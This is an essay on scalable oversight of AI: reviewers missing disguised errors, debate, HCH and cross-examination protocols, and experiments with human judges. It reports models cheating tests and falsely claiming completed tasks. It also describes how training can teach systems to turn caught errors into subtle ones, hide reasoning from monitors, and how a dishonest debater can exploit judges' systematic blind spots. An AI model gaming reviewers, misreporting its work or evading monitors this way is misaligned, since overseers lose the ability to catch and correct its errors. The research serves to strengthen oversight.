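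Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in all. Training might then teach the system to correct every kind of error they caught, or to correct half of them and turn the other half into subtle errors. The second outcome would satisfy the reviewers almost as well.

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed |
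|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| All caught errors corrected | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Half corrected, half disguised | 63 | 13 | 50 |

If the system corrects its errors, training is worthwhile, although reviewers now catch only about a third of the remaining errors. If it disguises half of them, the number of missed errors nearly doubles. The developers can't easily tell which happened, because the number of caught errors falls steeply in both cases, to 9 or 13.

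There is some reason to expect models to disguise their errors. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. People can currently catch many such errors. These figures show that models cut corners under pressure, but they don't measure whether training has moved errors to places reviewers don't check.

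Summaries are especially likely to mislead, because an agent rewarded for the pharmacist's approval will learn to leave out steps like step 150. This argument is weaker when developers train the system using answers they know to be correct, as in prover-verifier training, because the system then loses reward for a wrong answer even if nobody notices it. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about tasks where nobody has such answers. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment might go unnoticed until a dangerous system is released.

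AI systems' errors may also be hard to find because some will be unlike human errors and because errors can depend on one another. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe are weak evidence if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption. If an agent chose a few key papers, the evidence would be easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

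AI systems can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. A strict page limit might therefore protect the pharmacist from being misled as well as save her time, though reviewing a dose is quite different from discussing politics with a stranger.

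### What the full account hides

Giving overseers everything would not necessarily avoid these dangers, because a full account that nobody can read also hides errors. The pharmacist had only an 8% chance of noticing a single flaw in the 200 steps. Training the agent on reviewers' approvals could make this worse, because it gives the agent little incentive to fix steps that reviewers rarely reach.

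The full account may also lack the reasoning that mattered. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour by AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing down any working, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

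More text can make a monitor less accurate, even one that never tires. In a British test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an AI monitor missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the action log, and 51% when it also saw the model's full reasoning. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that overly complex explanations can also cause the opposite mistake, making people distrust good outputs.

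The reply shows that the full account isn't a safe default. But everyone who relies on a bad summary misses the same thing, while readers of a long text can miss different things. If ten pharmacists each read 20 random steps of the full account, each has an 8% chance of catching the flaw, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰). If all ten read a half page that omits the flaw, the chance is zero, and adding reviewers won't help unless some of them read something else.

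Lack (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would go further and discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons for their outputs, because readers mistake fluent reasoning for a real explanation. That seems too strong, given how much written explanations helped people with LSAT problems. But the risk of that mistake is a good reason to give the pharmacist evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. Even if both the half page and the full record omitted step 150, a patient among the twenty worked cases whose kidneys failed between admissions would still have a visibly wrong dose. The agent could hide that too if it picked the twenty patients, so the hospital should pick them.

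## Oversight designs that assume an ideal judge

A hospital that trusted neither the half page nor the full record might want an oversight procedure with a mathematical guarantee. Computer scientists have designed several, in which a person makes only a few judgements about work far too long for anyone to read. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about that person. Some designs assume someone with almost unlimited time or helpers, while others assume an idealised judge who can answer only a few questions but answers them all correctly.

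### An overseer who never rates anything

Paul Christiano proposed an AI agent that does what its overseer *would* approve of. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer is called Hugh. Before acting, the agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option "if he considered it at length", and takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't rate anything himself, because the agent predicts what he would say after very long thought, with many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

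This imagined Hugh resembles Railton's ideal adviser and raises a similar worry, that thinking for a very long time might change him. Christiano suggests that Hugh could come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. Christiano thinks it is safer to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. An agent could predict the result of this moderate idealisation more easily.

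Hindsight causes a different problem. Suppose the agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the imagined Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the better option 1 and the other option 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives. Hugh's ratings are accurate whether or not the bridge holds, but they lead the agent to take a foolish risk. Even though Hugh knows the outcome, his ratings need to account for the agent's uncertainty. He can do this by penalising needless caution only slightly, for example by giving 0.999 for staying put when the bridge is sound. Staying put then has an expected rating of about 0.999, against 0.99 for driving, so the agent stays put.

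In practice, an agent might have to learn about the imagined ratings from real ones, and the real Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them. An agent that searched for the highest rating could find those actions. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so the agent would not do it. This seems right, but it requires Hugh to understand the agent's internal decisions well enough to tell such a search from a harmless one.

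### A thousand copies with ten minutes each

Another of Christiano's proposals, HCH, replaces one long period of thought with many short ones. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and its definition is also circular. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as that person would if he had the machine. So he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

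Suppose the pharmacist splits her question into ten smaller ones and gives each to a copy of herself. Each copy does the same, and so do the copies below them. With three levels of copies, there are 1,111 pharmacists, counting the original. At ten minutes each, they spend about 185 hours in total on the dosing change, which is more than enough time for 200 steps.

Christiano once called HCH his best way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but admitted it had plenty of problems. One is that a big question may not split into pieces that a person can answer in ten minutes. The copies will find the conflict between steps 12 and 150 only if one of them thinks to ask about both. Christiano says nobody knows whether a long chain of people who each think briefly would do as well as one person thinking for a long time.

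Errors also add up. If each of the 1,111 pharmacists independently gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, and every answer mattered, the chance of no mistakes would be about 1 in 70,000 (0.99¹¹¹¹). Asking several copies the same question would remove many random slips. But the pharmacists are all copies of one woman, so if she wrongly assumes the software uses the latest kidney result, all 1,111 do.

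A defender of HCH might put the expertise in a manual instead. A team of safety researchers would study how people split up questions, test their methods and write instructions for the person to follow. But the team would then have to foresee most of the ways reasoning can go wrong, and part of HCH's appeal was that ordinary human judgement would catch problems nobody had foreseen.

### Debate before an error-free judge

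In debate, AI systems look for the important questions, and the person only has to settle them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two systems that each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Both systems may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

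In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full answer would depend on every possible argument and counterargument, including those about beaches or the weather in February, but the judge hears only one line of argument. If both systems argue well, that line is evidence about the rest.

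To find out how much such a judge could decide, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Unaided, H can answer the class of questions called P. If an AI system may offer an argument x for H to check, the class grows to NP, the questions with answer ∃x H(q, x), or "there is some x that H accepts". If a second system may reply with y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there is some x that H accepts whatever the reply y". Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula.

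When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The 2018 theorem is that each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge for whom the best play in such a debate gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one system, the proposer, claims there are 169. It must then say how many are in each half of the range. It says 95 below 500, which is correct, and 74 above, which is one too many. The other system, the challenger, points to the upper half, and the proposer has to split that too. After about ten halvings, only one number is left, say 851, which the proposer must claim is prime. The judge finds that 851 is 23 × 37, so the challenger wins. The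 judge only had to do a few additions and test one number, without counting the other primes.

However, a person in a hurry could easily mistake 851 for a prime. The debater defending the false total would then win, even though the challenger objected in the right place. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theorem and real people. In their model, judges are "limited but free of error" and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

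Their model allows for some human limits. A judge who can consider only three statements at a time can still settle very hard problems in theory, which is encouraging because people can hold only about four chunks in mind. The judge also doesn't have to understand every term. If both systems agree on three statements about "forgetful functors" and disagree about whether a fourth follows from them, someone who has never heard of a functor may be able to check the logic. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. Two AI systems chose a few pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal and could not lie about them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

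HCH and debate both break a hard question into smaller ones. PSPACE is also the class of problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly splitting them into smaller problems, to polynomial depth, which is roughly what the copies in HCH do. Debate has the advantage that the judge doesn't have to think of the right smaller questions, because the challenger has an incentive to find them. But both designs still depend on a person answering the last question correctly.

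### Reading 23 bits out of a million

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by *debate query complexity*. For a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer for every input of n bits, the debate query complexity is the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, for the honest side to be able to win whatever the other side writes. The debate itself can be any length.

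They keep this number small by cross-examination. Each step of the computation is a logical operation that takes two inputs and returns 0 or 1. Suppose the proposer says the answer to the whole question is 0, meaning no.

1. The proposer writes down the result of every step.
2. The challenger either accepts the computation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If the proposer's last step gives 1, the challenger can simply point to that.
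3. The judge reads which step the challenger chose, then reads the result the proposer wrote for that step and for its two inputs.
4. The challenger wins if the step is wrong or the final result is 1. Otherwise the proposer wins.

A wrong answer requires at least one wrong step, so an honest challenger can always point to one. False accusations against an honest proposer fail because it makes no wrong steps. Specifying one step in a computation of s steps takes log₂ s bits. The judge then reads three more bits, for a total of at most log₂ s + 3.

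For a computation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits. The challenger might point to step 700,000, an AND operation, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the proposer wrote 1 and 0 as the inputs and 1 as the result, the judge can see that the step is wrong without knowing what the computation is for. At one second per bit, the judge needs at most 23 seconds, while reading the result of every step would take about 12 days.

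The proposer needs to write everything down before it knows where the challenger will look. The original version of cross-examination, described by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*, uses the same idea. They ran debates between people and found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity by claiming, when challenged, to have meant whatever was most convenient. Their remedy was to let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with one another. A dishonest debater then has to settle every detail in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers.

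Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge can settle any problem that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. They write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 reads, however complex the problem, which is a little too optimistic. Twenty is roughly the minimum when every bit of the input matters, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about 2ᵏ different places. Their upper bound depends on the length of the computation. If a million-bit input required 2⁴⁰ steps, they could guarantee only that 43 reads are enough. The general result is still impressive, because 43 bits is a tiny fraction of the input.

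The proof of that general result applies cross-examination to the judge. After an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out the judge's reasoning about the debate step by step, and the challenger points to a mistake in it. The judge then checks that one step instead of doing all the reasoning. This works when everyone can list the judge's steps, as they can for a program but not for a pharmacist's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of reads changes when a debate has to consult people about their values.

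### One weak spot is enough

The theorem limits how much the judge reads but doesn't address how accurately the judge reads it. Suppose a person misjudges 1% of single steps. If these errors are random, they do little damage because the outcome depends on one check. A dishonest proposer would succeed 1% of the time, and a majority vote of three independent judges would reduce that to about 0.03%.

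Systematic errors are far more dangerous than random ones. If people always misjudge the same 1% of steps, a computation of 2²⁰ steps has about 10,500 places where a false step would pass, and a dishonest proposer needs only one. It can compute correctly up to that place, write a wrong result, and continue correctly from there. Every other step then follows from its inputs, so the challenger has only one false step to point to. The judge approves that step and so accepts the wrong answer. Three judges who share the error would all do the same. Not every false step changes the final answer, but even if only one in a thousand did, the proposer would have about ten to choose from.

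Longer computations make this worse. With 2⁴⁰ steps, the judge reads 43 bits instead of 23, but the number of weak spots rises from about 10,500 to 11 billion. A dishonest challenger has similar opportunities if people also see mistakes in some correct steps.

A real debate is more likely to end in a claim such as "this dose is safe for this patient" than in an AND operation, which few people would misjudge even 1% of the time. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, which is known as belief bias. Irving and colleagues discuss the case where a system opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. They suggest finding and training better judges, or at least learning which questions people cannot judge. They would also reward a system for admitting that a question is too hard to settle, if it can defend that admission. They consider honest ignorance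 acceptable but warn that "successful lies could be disastrous".

In a later paper on debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer could argue that a debate-trained system is safe to use for AI research. One of their key explicit assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people have to judge. They limit their argument to subjects in which they expect less systematic bias, exclude value judgements, and require a setting where a few wrong decisions can't do much harm. A hospital that lets an agent change its dosing software does not meet the last condition, because one wrong decision could kill someone.

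UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, attributes systematic human errors to causes such as limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. An AI system trained to win debates might find these errors faster than psychologists can catalogue them.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

UK AISI's alignment team has proposed a way to deal with human errors even when nobody knows where they are. The team assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a specified distribution (the possible questions and the probability of each). It concedes that this is still a big assumption, though a weaker one than assuming that people are always right.

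In the model, the person is an *oracle*, meaning that the rest of the procedure can use the person's answers but cannot examine how the person reached them. The proposer argues that a statement is true, and the oracle answers any question in the debate that calls for human judgement. Under the new rule, the challenger chooses a set of questions covering at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever one of those questions comes up in the debate, the challenger can replace the oracle's answer with any other.

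If a false argument relies on the pharmacist's mistaken belief about the kidney result, the challenger can defeat it by including that question in its set and supplying the right answer. The challenger can correct all her mistakes if they make up no more than ε of the distribution, but it can also replace her correct answers with wrong ones. When both systems have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which the proposer wins if and only if it has an argument that holds up despite errors on any fraction ε of questions.

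An honest proposer with a fragile argument therefore loses, so a loss doesn't show that the statement was false. The institute's team suggests having the protocol report uncertainty in such cases. For the computation of 2²⁰ steps, this removes all 10,500 weak spots. But if a single wrong step anywhere would change the answer, the protocol can never confirm that answer, even when it is correct.

Some arguments survive overturned answers much better than others. If a conclusion needs only a majority of 100 equally weighted cases, and 80 support it, the challenger has to overturn 30 answers to defeat it. A claim that a dosing change is safe is usually much more fragile, because one lethal dose outweighs any number of correct ones. Suppose all 200 steps of the agent's justification have to be right, and the proposer backs up each step with the same number of questions, decided by majority. The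 challenger then needs to overturn only half of the answers about one step, or 1 in 400 of the total, so an honest justification of this kind can win only if ε is below 0.25%. Adding more questions per step doesn't help, because the number of answers the challenger may overturn grows just as fast.

### One per cent of which questions?

The rule is incomplete until someone specifies the distribution of questions. It could be the questions people normally answer, or the questions that trained debaters end up asking, which may be very strange.

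Suppose questions about patients whose kidneys failed between admissions make up 0.5% of those the pharmacist normally answers. She could be wrong about every one of them and still be wrong less than 1% of the time. A dishonest proposer would steer the debate towards those patients. If the rule lets the challenger overrule her answers to 1% of the questions asked in the debate, the challenger can correct only a few of her mistakes, and the proposer wins. If the 1% instead refers to the questions she normally answers, the challenger can overrule everything she says about these patients. That stops the dishonest proposer, but an honest one can no longer establish anything that depends on her judgement about them.

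The same difficulty affects almost any specialised subject, since each makes up a tiny share of the questions people answer. Using the debate's own questions avoids this, and developers can observe which questions trained systems ask. But we then have less reason to believe that people are wrong on only 1% of them, because one side may have chosen the questions because they are easy to get wrong.

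Measuring ε is also hard, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers could give a random sample of the questions to teams of experts with far more time than the judge has, and treat the experts' verdicts as correct. If the judge agreed with the experts on all 299 questions in a sample, the developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. To show that it was below the 0.25% that the 200-step justification needs, they would need agreement on all 1,197 questions in a larger sample. They would also have to assume that experts and judges don't make the same mistakes.

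Another suggestion is to raise ε until the method stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Its proposer admits this isn't a great option. It seems backwards, because it measures how much human error the method can tolerate while remaining useful, rather than how much error there is.

The equilibrium also assumes debaters of unlimited power, which real systems lack. The challenger's set of questions could be far too large to write down. One workaround is to freeze a copy of the challenger at the start of the debate and ask it, one question at a time, whether that question belongs to the set. Resetting the copy after each answer keeps it consistent, and testing it on random questions shows whether it objects too often. But the challenger would need to work out which human answers to distrust before the copy is frozen. A limited challenger can also choose only sets it can describe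 efficiently, so it might be unable to exclude human errors that follow no simple pattern.

Debaters' limited computing power is a problem for debate even when the judge is perfect. A dishonest proposer can give an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither system can find. If the rules treat an argument as sound when the challenger can't locate its flaw, the proposer wins. In the 2018 model, an honest system might also need an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These protocols remove one unrealistic assumption about the debaters but still assume a perfect judge.

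### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Fragile arguments also make flaws hard to find, and one recent debate protocol penalises them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the proposer says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so a challenger that picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the proposer says that only 50 do, a single bad paper could make the claim false, and the chance of picking it may be as low as 1 in 50.

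Under this protocol, the challenger can object that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, and the proposer loses if the objection is right. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters, and the proposer has to break that part down in turn. After d rounds, a person judges the part that remains. The sensitivity ρ is about 4 for the claim with 66 papers and 50 for the claim with 50 papers. If every round has a sensitivity of at most ρ, the protocol exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and running it many times makes exposure nearly certain. The challenger needn't know which part is false, so obfuscated arguments are much less of a threat. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as an oracle.

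These designs still assume that the person judges the last part correctly, but the effect of judging errors can be estimated. With ρ = 4 and one round, a false claim has at least a 25% chance of exposure, which falls only to 24% if the judge is wrong about 1% of the parts that the sampling reaches. With three rounds, the guaranteed chance falls from 1.6% to 0.6%, and with four it vanishes, because 1/256 is less than 1%. Errors also hurt honest proposers. With three rounds and a perfect judge, it takes 191 runs to expose a false claim with 95% probability. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true parts, an honest proposer has an 85% chance of losing at least one of those runs. Sturdy arguments therefore give some protection against a fallible judge, but mainly when the debate is short.

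Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use sturdy arguments to do without the challenger. In one protocol, a single AI system commits to a complete list of the questions it would put to people and the answers it expects, and proves that its conclusion follows from the list. The verifier then puts a random sample of the questions to real people. Suppose the argument is sturdy enough that changing any 1% of the answers would leave the conclusion the same. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, about 300 spot checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% or fewer are false, the errors don't change the conclusion.

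Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion based on human judgement ought to be this robust anyway, because people make mistakes. When the questions are fixed in advance, the same margin can cover those mistakes, as long as they and the system's false entries together stay below 1%. Where a conclusion is too fragile, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Both methods would help with slips, but they would do little about the pharmacist's belief in the latest kidney result if her colleagues share it.

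This approach requires a few hundred human judgements, where cross-examination requires one, and it can't handle every computation. If a conclusion depends on every answer being right, a verifier without a second system to point out mistakes would have to check nearly all of them. The 200-step justification depends on every step in this way, so the pharmacist would again have to read all of it unless the agent could find an argument that still holds when one step is wrong.

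## How human judges of AI debates perform

The guarantees for debate depend on how reliably people judge, and several research teams have measured this. In a typical experiment, researchers choose questions with known answers, have two AI systems argue opposite sides, and ask a non-expert which side is right. Many experiments also include consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

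These debates are much simpler than the ones in the theorems. The AI systems make a few short speeches and the person then decides the whole question, whereas in theory the debaters narrow the dispute until the person has only one small step to check. The error rates in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate ε, the share of small questions that people get wrong, but they do show whether hearing both sides helps people at all.

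### One side or two

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first said whether they accepted a general claim, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three speeches of up to 100 words.

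Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Most people started out wrong, so random switching would also have raised the score, but only about 14 of the 23 switches would then have been improvements. The debates therefore seem to have helped. The final score is still poor, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

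Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. This group's initial accuracy happened to be ten points higher than the debate group's, and the difference in final accuracy is small enough to be chance. The evidence for debate therefore comes more from how people changed their answers than from their final accuracy.

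In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a subject people already had firm opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

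The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side, which helps explain why consultancy failed. Judges who began with the wrong answer and heard the consultant argue for the right one ended up right 74.7% of the time, but judges who began with the right answer and heard the consultant argue against it ended up wrong 50.7% of the time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

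The 15.2-point advantage that Rahman and colleagues emphasise for debate among people with mainstream views is the gap between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised these people's accuracy by 6.9 points, and about half of the gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics also gained about 7 points from debate, and their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The paper's text reports this difference as not significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. With about 220 sessions of each kind, the text is more likely to be right.

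In the experiment on scientific topics, people who began with a false general belief improved the most, from 20.0% correct before the debate to 44.4% after, although the gain was not significant for this group alone. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed. On that question, 58.4% of people were right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

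### When people know the AI is usually right

A consultant that argues for a random side is right half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, which is easy to beat. The pharmacist, by contrast, knows which dosing change the agent recommends and that the agent is usually right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

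GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research but would have done as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a search exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing should become about 79% sure. The mistake is to treat a weak search as a thorough one. These searches were probably weak, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions about its wrong answers would point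 a non-expert in a useful direction.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who simply talked to it scored 69%, which was significantly worse. People who first read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

A longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that people who saw both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong, which is the effect an overseer most needs. But this result comes from an exploratory analysis that the published version leaves out. People who saw both sides also moved less towards the model's answers in general, and anyone who trusts a system less will tend to do better on its errors.

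In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation for this result, that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. For example, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the others from four options, for a score of 55%. If a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the person can use its answers for the other 60% and score 82% without catching any of its mistakes. This advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

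### Style and speaking order

Hearing both sides helps only if people respond more to the arguments themselves than to how they are presented. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested this with 369 people, who each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both systems had the whole story and were told not to invent facts, but the judges knew only what the debaters told them. In most debates, one side used one of four kinds of manipulation: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length.

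Together, the four kinds of manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half its debates would therefore win about 59% of them. The estimates for the individual kinds ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant by itself, but far fewer people saw each kind, so this is not evidence that any of them is harmless. The smaller samples also make it too early to say which kind is worst.

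Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so cruder attempts might have less effect. But a system that adapted to each judge might be more persuasive than the AI systems in the study, which were only following instructions to use a particular kind of rhetoric.

Speaking order may matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the stories themselves could explain some of this difference. If the two groups were about the same size, people chose the first speaker about 61% of the time and were right only about 52% of the time, so telling the truth was barely an advantage. The task was hard because the innocent suspects were the ones earlier readers had found most suspicious.

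After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly said which side had used manipulation. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a trick may help people resist it, but they may also be quicker to see tricks in an argument they have already rejected. People who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. An inexpensive follow-up experiment could require some judges to list the physical evidence for each side before deciding.

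### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the debaters had that judges lacked | How the dishonest side argued | How often people were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Broad knowledge of science | Defended an assigned false statement and a wider false claim | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources about COVID-19 | Defended an assigned position with citations | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
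| Liu and colleagues | The full detective story | Used only facts from the story, sometimes with manipulation | About 52% after |
| Recchia and colleagues (preliminary) | Some knowledge of law, surgery and Lojban | Wrote one argument for the wrong answer | 73% after, with the model alone at 75% |

Debate seems to help when the honest side can produce a fact that the judge can recognise as settling the question. In one of the science debates, the question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research into them. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. Its opponent had to insist that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, because Carro and colleagues had told it to stay consistent with a wider false claim. A debater that could choose its own lie would choose one that was harder to refute.

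In the COVID-19 experiment, the honest side could cite sources that the judge hadn't seen. It had no such advantage with the detective stories, because both sides were interpreting the same facts. In the questions about law and surgery, people could look up facts themselves but lacked the training to see which ones mattered.

Earlier experiments fit this explanation. When debaters can quote from a passage that the judge can't see, debate tends to beat consultancy, but the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence, not from checking arguments better. In their tests, AI judges could see everything, and one AI system criticised another's solution to a coding or logic problem. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models.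 In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

This explanation is still a conjecture, because no one has varied the task, the hidden information and the debaters' instructions in a single experiment. If it is right, a second AI system would help the pharmacist much more by pointing to a patient whose kidneys had failed and whose new dose was too high than by disputing whether the code was "well tested".

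### Juries and confidence

Groups might do better than a single judge. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, explained in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022), a majority vote becomes more accurate as a jury grows if jurors make their mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, a bigger jury does worse. With 101 jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each juror is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

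After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These gains of about 19 points are the largest in the study, but the debates account for most of them. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 48% of the time before a debate and 59% after. Voting therefore added perhaps four points to the final score. It also lowered the starting score, as the theorem predicts when most jurors are wrong, which makes the improvement look bigger. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did.

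Discussing a debate with others did not make people more accurate. Among those who discussed one in small groups for three to ten minutes, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who began with a false general belief grew more confident during the discussion, from 63 to 68 points, while their accuracy stayed at 48%.

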